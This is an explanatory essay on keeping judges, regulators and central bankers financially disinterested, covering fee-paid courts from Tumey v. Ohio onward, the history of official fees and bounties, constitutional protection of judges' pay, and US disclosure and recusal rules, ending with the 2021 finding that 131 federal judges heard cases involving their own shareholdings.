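# Fixed salaries, tenure and trading bans for judges, regulators and central bankers

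## How money can sway a public decision, and the tools against it

Judges, regulators and central bankers make decisions that are worth a great deal of money to other people. Governments try to keep these officials *financially disinterested*, meaning that they neither gain nor lose money from what they decide. The usual tools are a salary that does not depend on their decisions, protection from dismissal, and limits on what they may own, trade or do for a living after leaving office. American prosecutors and tax collectors still worked for fees and commissions through much of the nineteenth century, and some minor judges, including the one in the leading American case on the subject, were still paid this way well into the twentieth.

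### Twelve dollars a conviction

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a conviction by the mayor of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people. Ohio had banned alcohol, and it let village mayors try liquor cases from anywhere in their county without a jury. North College Hill's county had more than half a million people and included Cincinnati. Mayor Pugh found Tumey guilty of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid the fine and the costs. Pugh himself received $12 of the costs, and he would have received nothing if he had acquitted Tumey. Over about seven months in 1923, his liquor cases brought him $696.35, roughly $100 a month on top of his regular salary.

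The fines also paid detectives and deputy marshals, who took 15 per cent of each, and the prosecuting lawyer, who took 10 per cent. The state and the village divided the fines between them. When a majority of the village's voters signed a petition against the scheme, Pugh replied that he would keep the "Liquor Court" going if the village needed the money and would close it if not.

The Court reversed the conviction. Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that a state denies a defendant due process (the fair legal procedure that the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees) when it tries him before a judge with "a direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in convicting him.

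Ohio's lawyers had argued that such fees were too small to influence anyone. Taft accepted that some interests are too small to count, such as that of a judge who is one of many thousands of townspeople sharing the benefit of a $20 fine, but he did not think this was true of $12 a case, which added up to $100 a month. His test was whether the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to convict on too little proof or to lean towards the state, regardless of whether the money had swayed Pugh. He conceded that many mayors might ignore twelve dollars, but said a fair procedure cannot depend on getting one of them. Ohio also pointed out that the evidence of guilt was clear and that Pugh had imposed the lowest fine the law allowed. Taft answered that Tumey had a right to an impartial judge even if he was guilty.

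In the ruling, Taft wrote that a legislature may, and often ought to, reward people who bring offenders to court, and that it may pay informers a percentage. He objected to giving such rewards to the person who decides the case. A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by the mayor of Xenia, another Ohio town. Fines from his court went into the general fund that paid his salary, but he received the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted, and he had no executive duties.

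### When the money goes to the town

Besides Pugh's own fees, Taft objected that Pugh, as the village's chief executive, was responsible for its finances and so had a motive to convict on the village's behalf. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this second ground was sufficient by itself in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972). Monroeville's mayor took no share of the fines he imposed, but his court supplied between 37 and 51 per cent of the village's revenue in each year from 1964 to 1968. When a new state law threatened this income, the village hired management consultants. Its police chief testified that, where he had a choice, he charged suspects under village ordinances instead of state law. Fines under the ordinances went to the village treasury.

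Justice William Brennan, for the majority, found the same "possible temptation" in the mayor's responsibility for the budget. He also rejected Ohio's two safeguards. One was a statute for disqualifying biased judges, but it seemed to require proof of special prejudice in the particular case, and the mayor of Monroeville faced the temptation in every case that could end in a fine. The other was a fresh trial in a higher court, but Brennan wrote that a defendant is entitled to a neutral judge at the first trial.

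Justice Byron White dissented, joined by Justice William Rehnquist. White wrote that the mayor had no direct financial stake. He was unwilling to assume that mayors in Ohio and similar officials in 16 other states would disregard their oaths, or would do so often enough to justify a blanket rule, and he preferred to decide case by case. The objection is serious because a blanket rule does exclude honest people. The reply is that nobody can observe a judge's motives, so a defendant who has to prove actual bias will nearly always fail.

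In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held unconstitutional a system that paid an unsalaried justice of the peace $5 for each search warrant he issued and nothing for one he refused. By his own account, he had issued some 10,000 arrest and search warrants. When a lawyer asked whether the $5 entered his mind while he was considering an application, he said, "It has," and added, "It's only human nature to me." His testimony is good evidence that judges notice small sums, but it does not show that the money changes their rulings. Evidence on that has to come from the statistical studies of fee-paid courts.

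In practice, the principle has been narrower than *Ward* might suggest. The Ohio Attorney General wrote in 1974 that the decision cast doubt on the whole system of mayors' courts, but the courts survived. Ohio and Louisiana are the only two states that still let mayors preside, according to the Butler County Common Pleas Court's *Municipal and County Courts*. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, discusses work by Logan and Wright and explains that due process stops judges from benefiting personally from fines but does not forbid the government to benefit.

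### From fees to salaries

North College Hill was a late example of what had once been the normal way to pay American officials. The legal historian Nicholas Parrillo describes the decline of this practice in *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), which covers 1780 to 1940. His summary, *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government* (2014), sorts the old payments into two kinds. *Facilitative payments* were fees for something the payer wanted, such as citizenship or title to a homestead. *Bounties* were rewards for doing something to a person who did not want it done, such as a fee per conviction or a percentage of the unpaid tax that a collector uncovered.

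Fees and bounties both had sensible arguments behind them. In 1770, as the Boston Review recounts, the Maryland assembly argued that officials on a fixed salary would work less diligently than officials paid for each service. Legislators offered bounties because unpaid or barely paid local officers were reluctant to enforce laws that their neighbours hated. In an interview for *A Century of Reform*, an episode of the American history programme BackStory, Parrillo put typical payments at perhaps $10 for a misdemeanour conviction and $20 for an ordinary felony, but $50 or $100 for a conviction under the laws against alcohol or gambling. He calls these payments an early attempt to fight corruption, in this case officers' habit of ignoring offences.

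Lawmakers first regulated facilitative payments and later banned them. An official with a monopoly on land titles could overcharge for them, and officials who lived on private fees could keep government running without asking the legislature for money. So between about 1775 and 1850, lawmakers increasingly fixed the price of each service by statute. But the price lists could not keep up with the services officials provided. Federal land officers, for example, asked their superiors whether they could charge settlers for help with filling in forms. The settlers wanted this help, but the superiors said the officers could not charge for it because Congress had not listed it. Officials made private deals anyway, and a ban on all such fees was at least easy to administer.

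Political pressure completed the move from fees to salaries. An official who earns a fee for each application he grants will read the law generously, and by about 1900 organised groups wanted it read strictly. Conservationists wanted land officers who could refuse homestead claims, and nativists wanted examiners who could refuse immigrants. Parrillo finds that fee-paid clerks naturalised people much faster and more willingly than the salaried examiners who replaced them. Paying salaries removed the officials' financial interest, but it was not simply neutral, because it favoured nativists over immigrants.

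Bounties failed for another reason. They produced a lot of enforcement, but resistance to the unpopular laws did not fall and may have grown. In Birmingham, Alabama, according to a Cato Institute review of the book, policemen who were paid per arrest arrested so many black workers that the workers began leaving for towns where the police would bother them less. Employers then pressed the city to end the payments. Parrillo's explanation is that people obey an authority more readily when they can believe it has no private motive. Lawmakers put enforcers on salaries to earn that trust.

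Parrillo's legislators worried that nobody would accept even correct decisions, which is a second reason to want disinterested officials, beyond Taft's worry about wrong decisions. Parrillo's evidence is about why lawmakers acted, and does not measure whether salaried officials judged any better.

### Four channels of pressure

A salary removes only one financial motive. The Cato review objects that modern prosecutors, who are no longer paid per conviction, pursue high-profile cases to win higher office. Parrillo himself notes that district attorneys were given salaries but not job security, since they still face election every few years. Money and career concerns can influence a decision through four channels, and a tool that blocks one may do nothing about the others.

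Money can sway a decision when the official gains from the outcome, as in *Tumey*. The gain may come from a fee or a bonus, or equally from property. A drug regulator who owns shares in a manufacturer grows richer when the agency approves the company's product, even though no one pays the regulator anything.

Whoever sets an official's pay or can dismiss him can punish him for his decisions. The mayor of Xenia passed the test in *Dugan* although his fellow commissioners voted on his salary, because nothing in the case suggested that acquittals would reduce it. If the commissioners had routinely cut the pay of lenient mayors, his fixed salary would not have protected defendants. The US Constitution removes this threat for federal judges by forbidding cuts to their pay while they hold office.

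A central banker who knows of an interest-rate decision before the public does can trade on that inside knowledge, even if the decision was honest and sound. Planning such a trade may give him a reason to care about when the decision is announced or how much it surprises the market. The public may also come to suspect him of having that motive.

The hope of a later job is the hardest of the four to observe, because no money changes hands while the official is in office. People call the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate the *revolving door*. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), some reviewers could not work on certain products in early 2026 because they were interviewing for jobs in the pharmaceutical industry, according to Newsmax's *FDA to Offer Cash Bonuses for Faster Drug Reviews* (2026), which drew on Associated Press reporting.

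| Tool | Channel it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | Gain from the outcome, when it comes through pay | Gain through shares; pressure from whoever can cut the salary or refuse a rise |
| Tenure (secure office) | Punishment by dismissal | Punishment through pay, unless the law protects that too; gain through shares |
| Holding ban | Gain from the outcome, when it comes through assets | Bonuses; assets that the ban does not list |
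| Trading rule | Trading on inside knowledge | Gains on assets that the official already owns and simply keeps |
| Limits on later work | Hope of a later job | Jobs outside the limits or after they expire; elected office |

An official who owns bank shares and never sells them breaks no trading rule, yet he profits from every decision that helps banks. A ban on holding the shares would prevent this. None of the five tools would have helped in Monroeville, where the mayor's temptation came from the village budget. The remedy there is to have cases judged by someone who isn't responsible for the budget.

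### Rival views of the remedy

People who agree on how money can sway officials still disagree about the remedy. Some would protect an official's pay and position and then trust him, which is the model for federal judges. The strongest form of this protection is *tenure during good behaviour*, which lets an official serve without a fixed term and lose office only for serious misconduct. Critics reply that protecting officials from punishment for honest decisions also makes it hard to punish them for lazy ones. They would keep officials removable, so that voters or an elected president can answer for what they do. *For-cause removal* is a compromise that allows dismissal only for reasons stated in law, such as neglect.

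The lightest remedy for conflicts over private wealth is disclosure with *recusal*, in which the official declares what he owns and steps aside from any decision that affects it. Like White's dissent, this deals with conflicts one at a time. It suits an official who has one awkward shareholding and many unrelated decisions. It suits a specialist regulator much less well, because her shares in the industry would conflict with nearly all her work. The alternative for her is to ban the asset and require *divestiture*, its sale or other disposal. For a central banker, no list of forbidden companies would be long enough, because an interest-rate decision moves the price of almost everything. That is the argument for restricting when and how central bankers trade, for instance through a *blackout period* around each rate-setting meeting.

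Advocates of pay for results argue that disinterest is not enough. Economists call a fixed salary a *low-powered incentive* because it varies little or not at all with measured results, so it gives an official no financial reason to cheat or to hurry. Thomas Brackett Reed, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, argued in 1887 that officials who pursue federal crimes need a self-interest like the one that drives the criminals.

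In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, revived the idea when he told staff that the agency would pay bonuses to reviewers who finished ahead of schedule. *FDA To Offer Bonus Payments for Speedy Drug Reviewers* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that the payments would depend on "weighted time savings" and on the quality and complexity of the work. Makary has since left the agency, and its separate fast-track review scheme appears to have stalled, according to *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026), published in November. Unlike Pugh's twelve dollars, the bonus would be available whether a reviewer approved or refused a drug. But it would still reward whichever answer took less time to reach, and how much harm that did would depend on how well the agency could measure quality.

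## Judges' guaranteed pay and tenure

American federal judges get no bonuses. Article III of the US Constitution, which sets up the federal courts, gives them tenure during good behaviour and a salary that Congress may raise but may not cut while they serve. A judge can therefore rule against the government that employs her without risking her job or income. She may still own shares in a company that appears before her, in which case the remedy is recusal.

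### Why judges need both protections

Guaranteed pay and tenure for judges come from England. In 1701 Parliament passed the Act of Settlement, mostly to keep the crown in Protestant hands, and included a clause about judges. Once the new royal line took over, judges would hold office *quamdiu se bene gesserint*, for as long as they behaved well, and their salaries would be "ascertained and established". A king who disliked a ruling could then dismiss the judge only if both Houses of Parliament asked him to.

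Parliament could still lower an "established" salary later. A statute of 1760 ruled out any reduction while a judge's commission lasted, as Chief Justice Warren Burger recounted in *United States v. Will* (1980), a U.S. Supreme Court case about judges' pay. But in 1761 the king took tenure away from judges in the American colonies, who from then on served only as long as he pleased. The Declaration of Independence lists this among the colonists' grievances, together with the king's control of the judges' salaries.

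Alexander Hamilton made the classic defence of protecting both pay and office in *The Federalist 78* and *The Federalist 79*, two essays published in May 1788 to win support for the new Constitution. He argued that courts are the weakest part of a government because they command no soldiers, spend no public money and rely on the executive to carry out their rulings. Yet they must sometimes refuse to apply a statute because it violates the constitution, which means defying the legislature and perhaps most voters. Few judges would have the courage to do this if the people they defied could punish them.

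A legislature that cannot dismiss a judge can still put pressure on her if it votes on her salary every year. After a ruling it dislikes, it can cut her salary until she gives way or leaves for work that will support her. It may never have to make the cut, since the judge knows that it could. In Hamilton's words, "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." He thought vague promises were no protection. The Massachusetts constitution guaranteed its senior judges "permanent and honorable salaries", but he wrote that legislatures in some states had evaded language of this kind.

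A guaranteed salary is not enough on its own, because it lasts only as long as the job. A judge with a fixed salary and a four-year appointment still has to think about who will reappoint her. Hamilton argued that temporary appointments would destroy judges' independence however a country arranged them. He expected judges to try to please the president or the legislature if one of them made the appointments, to avoid offending either if they decided together, and to court popularity if the voters decided.

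Hamilton also argued that permanent tenure would help recruit good judges. He reasoned that judges have to know a great mass of precedent, so few people are qualified, and those few would be reluctant to leave well-paid legal work for a temporary post. He considered this much less important than independence, and he had no means of testing whether better pay brings in better judges.

### Rises but no cuts

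The Constitution's Compensation Clause entitles judges to "a Compensation, which shall not be diminished during their Continuance in Office". The delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 had first agreed that Congress could neither raise nor lower judges' pay. Gouverneur Morris persuaded the others to allow increases, partly because of inflation. James Madison objected that judges might defer too much to Congress while it considered whether to pay them more. He suggested tying their salaries to the price of wheat or something else of lasting value. Morris replied that changes in the economy could make this unfair to judges as well, and the convention sided with him.

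The delegates barred cuts to judges' pay but allowed raises, so judges could still hope for one. They knew this was a compromise, and they did not make it for the president, whose pay can't change during his term. Hamilton's explanation was that a salary that is adequate when a president takes office will probably still be adequate four years later, whereas a judge may serve for decades.

The clause protects only judges of the courts that Article III covers. During the Depression, Congress cut judges' pay but exempted those whom the Constitution protected, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which judges those were. According to Justia's *Compensation*, an annotated guide to the clause, judges in the District of Columbia kept their full pay, but judges of the Court of Claims, which Congress had created under its other powers, did not.

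### Four blocked rises

A cut in judges' pay is harder to recognise when Congress withdraws a promised rise than when it votes for a lower salary. In 1975 Congress gave judges the same annual cost-of-living rises as ordinary federal employees, taking effect each 1 October. In each of the next four years it blocked or reduced the rise for judges, its own members and senior executive officials. Thirteen district judges sued, and a fourteenth later joined them. In *Will*, the Supreme Court reached different conclusions for different years.

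| Rise due on 1 October | Size of the rise | When the president signed the law against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 4.8% | 1 October 1976, during the working day | Unconstitutional cut |
| 1977 | 7.1% | 11 July 1977 | Valid |
| 1978 | 5.5% | 30 September 1978 | Valid |
| 1979 | 12.9%, which Congress reduced to 5.5% | 12 October 1979 | Unconstitutional cut |

The Court's test was whether the rise had already taken effect when the president signed the bill cancelling it. On 30 September 1978, a district judge earned $54,500 a year and expected about $57,500 from the next day. Because the president signed on 30 September, she lost the expected rise, but her existing salary was not diminished. If he had signed on 2 October, her salary would have been cut by about $3,000, even though she would have had the higher salary for only a day.

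This is almost exactly what happened in 1976. The rise took effect at the start of 1 October, and the president signed the law a few hours later. The government asked the Court to follow the old convention of ignoring fractions of a day, which would have made the two events simultaneous. Burger refused, because a constitutional right depended on the order in which they happened. The judges claimed only five months of lost pay, because a larger rise in March 1977 had taken their salaries above the disputed level.

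The law of 1978 had withheld the 5.5 per cent rise for one year only, so the rise took effect on 1 October 1979 along with a new one of 7 per cent, for a compounded total of 12.9 per cent. Eleven days later the president signed a law limiting the total to 5.5 per cent. Congress could not take back any of the increase, because judges' salaries already included the full amount.

The government also argued that the freezes were harmless because they treated judges no worse than other senior officials. Burger replied that the clause has no exception for cuts that apply to everybody. The judges argued that Congress had made the yearly rises part of their pay when it wrote the formula into law, so cancelling any of them was a reduction. The trial court had agreed, but Burger thought this reasoning would let courts force Congress to carry out an intention it had merely announced, on a matter that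 the Constitution leaves to Congress.

The resulting rule is easy to apply, but Congress can easily get round it by acting a day early. The Court left open the important question of whether Congress may withhold a future rise *in order to* influence judges. If it may, Madison's worry was justified.

Finding a judge to hear the case was also a problem, because every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices, stood to gain or lose from it, and a federal statute requires judges to step aside when they have a financial interest. The Court relied on the Rule of Necessity, under which a judge with an interest must hear a case if nobody else can. The earliest recorded use was in 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case in which he was a party. The justices ruled against their own financial interest on two of the four years, which is mildly reassuring, but a country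 still has no disinterested judges to decide disputes over judges' pay.

### Taxes on judges

Congress can also reduce a judge's take-home pay by taxing it. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that even the ordinary income tax unlawfully cut the pay of a judge who was already in office when Congress introduced it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that nobody could attack a judge's independence by making him pay the taxes everyone else pays. The Court gradually accepted his view and overruled the 1920 decision in *United States v. Hatter* (2001).

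*Hatter* was about two taxes. In 1982 Congress made federal employees, including judges, pay the tax for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. Most other American workers already paid this tax, which was between 1.30 and 1.45 per cent of salary. The Court allowed it because Congress is very unlikely to tax the whole working population as a disguised way to pressure judges.

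The other was the tax for Social Security, the public pension scheme. In 1983 Congress let about 96 per cent of existing federal employees choose whether to join. The remaining 4 per cent, who were senior officials and judges, had to join, but nearly all of them could avoid paying more than before if they were already contributing to a pension. Judges did not qualify for this relief because their pension requires no contributions, so they were almost the only people whose deductions had to rise, by about $2,000 a year. Few of them got much in return, as 95 per cent of active judges had already qualified for Social Security through earlier jobs.

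The government argued that the tax evened things out, since judges had been getting their pensions free. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, pointed out that a judge with life tenure can draw her salary for life just by staying in office, and that the free pension reflects this. Congress was using a tax to offset an advantage that the Constitution had deliberately given judges. Breyer accepted that Congress had meant no harm, but the Court did not require proof of hostile intent, just as it had not required proof of actual bias in *Tumey* and *Ward*.

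Congress had raised judges' salaries in 1984 by more than the tax took away, and the government said this cured any violation. Breyer answered that a later rise makes up for a cut only if Congress intended it to. For example, if Congress cuts some judges' pay by 20 per cent and later gives all judges a rise of 30 per cent, the first group is still 20 per cent behind the rest.

The decision drew criticism from two directions. Justice Antonin Scalia thought that the Medicare tax was unconstitutional too. He reasoned that exemption from it had been a benefit of federal employment, like a pension, and that the clause forbids reducing a judge's compensation whether or not anyone else loses out. *United States v. Hatter and the Taxation of Federal Judges* (2001), a pair of articles in the journal Tax Notes, argues instead that judges may be charged any generally applicable tax. Scalia's reading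 is closer to the words of the clause, while Breyer's is closer to its purpose if that purpose is to prevent pressure. Scalia's reading also has some support if, as the Court has often said, the clause is also meant to reassure lawyers who are thinking of becoming judges.

### When Congress promises a rise

Disputes over cancelled rises continued after *Will*. In the Ethics Reform Act of 1989, Congress banned judges from taking fees for speeches and limited their other outside earnings. It also gave them an automatic yearly rise tied to an official index of private-sector wages. The rise was the percentage change in the index minus half a percentage point, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 5 per cent. Judges received it whenever ordinary federal employees got their own rise, which only a presidential declaration of an emergency or serious economic trouble could stop.

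Congress then blocked the judges' rise for the fiscal years 1995, 1996, 1997 and 1999. Judges also got no rise in 2007 and 2010, because Congress did not pass the special authorisation that it believed another statute required. Under *Will*, the earlier freezes looked lawful as long as Congress had acted in time, and in 2001 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears many money claims against the government, agreed. The same court overruled itself in *Beer v. United States* (2012), holding that the Constitution barred Congress from going back on the 1989 promise to judges already in office.

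Chief Judge Randall Rader distinguished *Will* by comparing the two pay schemes. Judges could not predict their rises under the 1975 scheme, because advisers gathered several kinds of evidence and the president had discretion over the result. The 1989 scheme used a formula that anyone could calculate from a published index, and a lawyer might have given up a lucrative practice in reliance on it. Rader also stressed that Congress had offered the rises in exchange for judges giving up outside income.

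The bargain is the more persuasive of his two reasons. Congress had kept the part that restricted judges and dropped the part that paid them. The contrast between a vague formula and a precise one is less convincing, because *Will* depended on whether a rise had taken effect, and a rise can be precisely defined before it takes effect. Two judges dissented. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 22 April 2013, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Beer* (2013), but such a refusal does not mean that the justices agree with the result. *Beer* therefore protects judges who relied on the 1989 formula. It may do little for anyone else, as the court that decided it described the 1989 Act as a unique context.

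### What inflation can do to a guaranteed salary

None of these cases stops Congress from simply doing nothing. Imagine that it sets a judge's salary at $200,000 and leaves it there for ten years while prices rise by 3 per cent a year. At the end, goods that used to cost $100 cost about $134. Her $200,000 buys what about $149,000 would have bought at the start, so she has lost roughly 26 per cent of her buying power:

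$$1 - \frac{1}{1.03^{10}} \approx 0.256$$

She would need a salary of about $269,000 to regain her original purchasing power. Any court would have struck down an open 26 per cent pay cut by Congress, but the freeze is lawful. The Washington Legal Foundation (2012) noted that even in *Beer*, the judges who sued conceded that the clause does not require periodic rises to make up for inflation.

Something close to this has happened, but more slowly. Between 1969 and 1999, according to figures Breyer cited in *Hatter*, consumer prices rose by 363 per cent and district judges' salaries by 253 per cent, so their pay lost about 24 per cent of its buying power. Private-sector salaries rose by 421 per cent in the same period, so judges' pay fell even more relative to that of other workers.

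Nothing in these figures suggests that Congress was punishing judges. It had tied their pay to its own, and members who did not want voters to see them accepting a rise held down the judges' salaries along with theirs. A freeze is also a poor way to punish judges, because it hurts those Congress likes as much as the others. But erosion can indirectly damage financial disinterest, because judges whose salaries are too low look for other people to pay them, and those people may have interests of their own. According to *Beer*, 400 of the 935 active and senior judges in 1987, before the 1989 reform, reported outside income from teaching, speaking and other work, and more than half of those 400 earned between $16,624 and $39,500 from it. A congressional task force blamed the lack of salary rises for officials' growing reliance on speaking fees.

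### Pay commissions

One remedy is to have someone outside the legislature work out what judges should be paid. From 1969, the United States had a commission that reviewed the salaries of judges, members of Congress and senior officials every four years. It reported to the president, who sent his own recommendations to Congress, and a rise needed the approval of both Houses. Congress therefore had better information, but it still had the same reasons to refuse a rise.

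In the Provincial Judges Reference of 1997, the Supreme Court of Canada considered pay cuts that three provinces had imposed on their judges as part of wider public-sector savings. It held that a province may raise, freeze or cut judges' pay, but only after an independent commission has studied the question. The government can reject the commission's advice if it gives rational reasons, which a court may review. Judges may not bargain with the government over their pay, and the government may not let it fall below a basic minimum.

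An American judge's nominal pay cannot be cut, but she has almost no defence against a freeze, and inflation has in practice cost American judges more than nominal cuts have. The Canadian rule deals better with inflation because a government that wants to freeze judges' salaries for ten years has to justify this to a commission. However, it allows pay cuts in a budget crisis. The American rule needs no commission and leaves little room for argument.

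The Court of Justice of the European Union was more permissive in 2018, in a case brought by the Portuguese judges' association. Portugal had temporarily cut the pay of many public employees, including judges of its Court of Auditors, to reduce its budget deficit. The court agreed that judges need pay that matches the importance of their work to be independent. But it found that a temporary cut across much of the public sector did not threaten their independence. Under *Will*, the same cut would have been unconstitutional for American federal judges.

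### Who holds a permanent judge to account?

Guaranteed pay and tenure may also protect a judge who is lazy, slow or wrong for thirty years. Opponents of the Constitution made a version of this objection in the 1780s. Hamilton was replying in particular to a writer calling himself Brutus, who feared that the Supreme Court would gather power that nobody could check.

Hamilton's first answer was impeachment. The House of Representatives can accuse a judge of misconduct, and the Senate can try her, remove her and bar her from other offices. Impeachment covers a judge who takes bribes but not one who is merely bad at the job, and Hamilton wanted it that way. He wrote that nobody knows how to measure mental ability, so a power to remove judges for incapacity would mostly serve their enemies. He also rejected age limits such as New York's, which retired judges at sixty, and called the danger of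 an elderly bench "imaginary". This is the weakest part of his case, because people live longer now and an enemy can't use an age limit that applies to everyone to single out one judge. English judges are no easier to remove in practice, since Parliament has never used its power under the Act of Settlement against one of them.

Appeals are a better answer for everyday mistakes. A higher court can reverse a bad ruling while the judge who made it keeps her job and salary, so the person who lost gets a remedy and the judge has no reason to fear the next hard case. Judges usually explain their decisions in writing, so the higher court can examine their reasoning. Hamilton relied on this too when he wrote that strict rules and precedents should define a judge's duty in each case. But an appeal takes money and time, and it does little about a slow judge. There is also no appeal from the Supreme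 Court, the court that worried Brutus.

A single long, non-renewable term would meet part of the objection. Hamilton's argument against temporary judges depends mainly on reappointment, and a judge who cannot be reappointed has no need to please whoever makes that decision. But she would have to find something to do afterwards, and if she expects to return to a law firm, she may begin to consider its clients' interests a couple of years before her term ends.

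## Disclosure and recusal, the default rule

Guaranteed pay and tenure do not affect the shares a judge owns. American officials mostly have to disclose their private wealth and recuse themselves from matters that affect it, which is a lighter rule than a trading ban.

The main argument for this rule is that it burdens officials less than a ban on shareholding. Suppose a lawyer at the Department of Labor owns $20,000 of shares in a drug company. She may go her whole career without handling a matter that affects it. A ban would still make her sell, and perhaps pay tax on the gain, to prevent an unlikely conflict. Under recusal she keeps the shares, and a colleague takes over only if a matter affecting the company reaches her. The rule should also put fewer people off public office. Many candidates are in mid-career and have savings, as do their spouses, and recusal lets them keep most of their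 investments.

### What the criminal statute forbids

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take part "personally and substantially" in a *particular matter* in which she knows she has a financial interest. The section also covers the staff and directors of the Federal Reserve Banks. Her financial interests under the section include those of her spouse, her minor children, a business partner, an organisation that she serves as a director, trustee or employee, and anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job. The provision on job negotiations covers officials like the FDA reviewers who were interviewing with drug companies.

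The regulations under the statute, *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), define a particular matter as one focused on specific persons or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". A rule for meat-packing plants alone meets this definition, but a safety rule for every employer in the country does not, because employers are too large and diverse a group. A bill to reform the whole of health care is also too broad. However, writing the rules for a section of that bill that caps drug prices is a particular matter, because drug companies are an identifiable class.

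The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's interest. The regulations give the example of an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency who used to work for a waste company and will receive a pension of $500 a month from it starting at age 62. Section 208 lets him assess how the company handles hazardous waste, since nothing suggests that his findings would affect its ability to pay his pension. Under a separate rule, he should also consider whether a reasonable person would doubt his impartiality. If there is a real possibility of an effect, though, its size doesn't matter, so even an official who stands to gain ten dollars has a financial interest.

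### Small holdings, funds and waivers

Read literally, the statute would turn officials into criminals over trivial sums. Congress therefore allowed the Office of Government Ethics, which writes conflict rules for the executive branch, to exempt interests that are too remote or too small to matter. In the 2009 edition of the regulations, an official could take part if the holdings of her whole household (herself, her spouse and her minor children) stayed within these limits:

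| Interest | Limit |
|---|---|
| Shares in the parties to a contract, case or application | $15,000 in total |
| Shares in companies that such a matter affects but that are not parties to it | $25,000 in total, including any shares in the parties |
| Shares in companies that a general rule affects | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all of them |
| Funds that concentrate on the affected industry | $50,000 in total |
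| Diversified mutual funds | None |

The first limit was $5,000 until 2002, when the Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* tripled it. The limits apply to public companies, whose share prices can change. An official who monitors a contractor may start with less than $15,000 of its shares and find a year later that they are worth $17,500. She then has to step aside, sell the excess or ask for special permission. The regulations suggest leaving a standing order with a broker to sell any shares above the limit.

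It makes sense to have no limit for diversified funds, because a decision affecting one company usually has little effect on the value of the whole fund. If an official has $100,000 in a fund that keeps 1 per cent of its money in one company, her stake in that company is $1,000, and a decision that raised its share price by a tenth would earn her $100. If she held $100,000 of the company's shares directly, the same decision would earn her $10,000.

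An official over the limit can ask for a *waiver*, but she must describe the interest and the matter in full to whoever appointed her. That person can let her take part by finding, in writing and before she acts, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity. The Code of Federal Regulations lists factors to consider, including the kind of asset, its value, its share of her total wealth, how much discretion she has and how much the agency needs her. It excludes statements about her good character, much as Taft's test in *Tumey* did.

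Outside experts on advisory committees can get a waiver on easier terms. The agency only has to certify that its need for the expert outweighs the potential conflict, and it may consider how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified without such an interest. An expert can therefore serve with a holding that would be too large for an ordinary employee.

The person who grants either kind of waiver is the one who appointed the official and presumably wants her at work, which is the weak point of both. That person should consult the Office of Government Ethics "when practicable" and must send it a copy of the waiver, which members of the public can also get on request. Requests for waivers sometimes fail, and the Federal Reserve has refused one of its own governors a waiver from its trading rules.

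### A single share

Under section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, a federal judge must step aside if she knows that she, her spouse or a minor child living with them has a financial interest in a party, "however small". A judge who owns one share of a company therefore may not hear its lawsuit over a contract, even though an executive official with $14,000 of its shares may help to decide whether it gets that contract.

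Before 1974 the law disqualified a judge only for a "substantial" interest. That year Congress removed this test and required judges to keep themselves informed about their own holdings and make a reasonable effort to learn about their families'. It also stopped the parties from agreeing to overlook a judge's financial interest, which the judges' own ethics code had allowed. The ban on such agreements protects litigants who might not feel free to object to a judge they could meet again in another case.

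The recusal rule does not cover holdings in mutual funds unless the judge helps to manage the fund. A judge who discovers a shareholding after putting substantial time into a case may sell it and stay on the case, provided that the outcome could not have substantially affected the holding.

The strict rule for shares can also produce odd results. *Ethics. To recuse or not?* describes the case of Judge Barbier, who owned debentures, a kind of company bond, issued by Halliburton and Transocean. An appeals court held that he did not have to step aside, because a bondholder lends money to a company but does not own part of it. He would have had to step aside if he had owned one share in either company.

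The judges' rule is simpler to apply than the executive branch rule, because a judge needs only a list of company names, not the value of each holding. But it creates far more conflicts, most of them trivial, and the judge has to spot every one. Section 455 also sets no penalty for missing one, whereas violating section 208 is a crime.

### 685 cases

In September 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* assigned its reporter James Grimaldi to look into the finances of Amy Coney Barrett, then a Supreme Court nominee. He noticed that databases tracked the finances of members of Congress but not those of federal judges, according to the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism (2022). So he worked with the Free Law Project, a Californian non-profit, to build one from the judges' disclosure reports. He and his colleagues Coulter Jones and Joe Palazzolo then looked for cases in which a judge or the judge's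 family owned shares in a company involved.

They published the results in September 2021. The ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases* reports that 131 judges had heard 685 such cases since 2010, an average of about five each. The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves* adds that two-thirds of federal district judges had disclosed individual shareholdings, and about a fifth of these had heard at least one case they should have left to a colleague. The failure was therefore too common to blame on a few careless judges.

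The newspaper also found that about two-thirds of the rulings in these cases favoured the judge's financial interest. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because large companies can afford good lawyers and may win most of their disputes before any judge. A fair test would compare these rulings with rulings in similar cases by judges who owned none of the shares.

Many of the judges said they had not known about the conflict, and 56 of them notified the parties after the reporters got in touch, according to The Daily Beast's *131 Judges Broke Law by Overseeing Cases With Conflict of Interest*. One judge told the newspaper, "I am mortified," and "I just blew it" (reprinted in RealClearInvestigations, 2021). Northeastern Global News' *Federal judges' financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts' year-end review of the courts, in which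 he blamed a "serious problem of inadequate ethics training."

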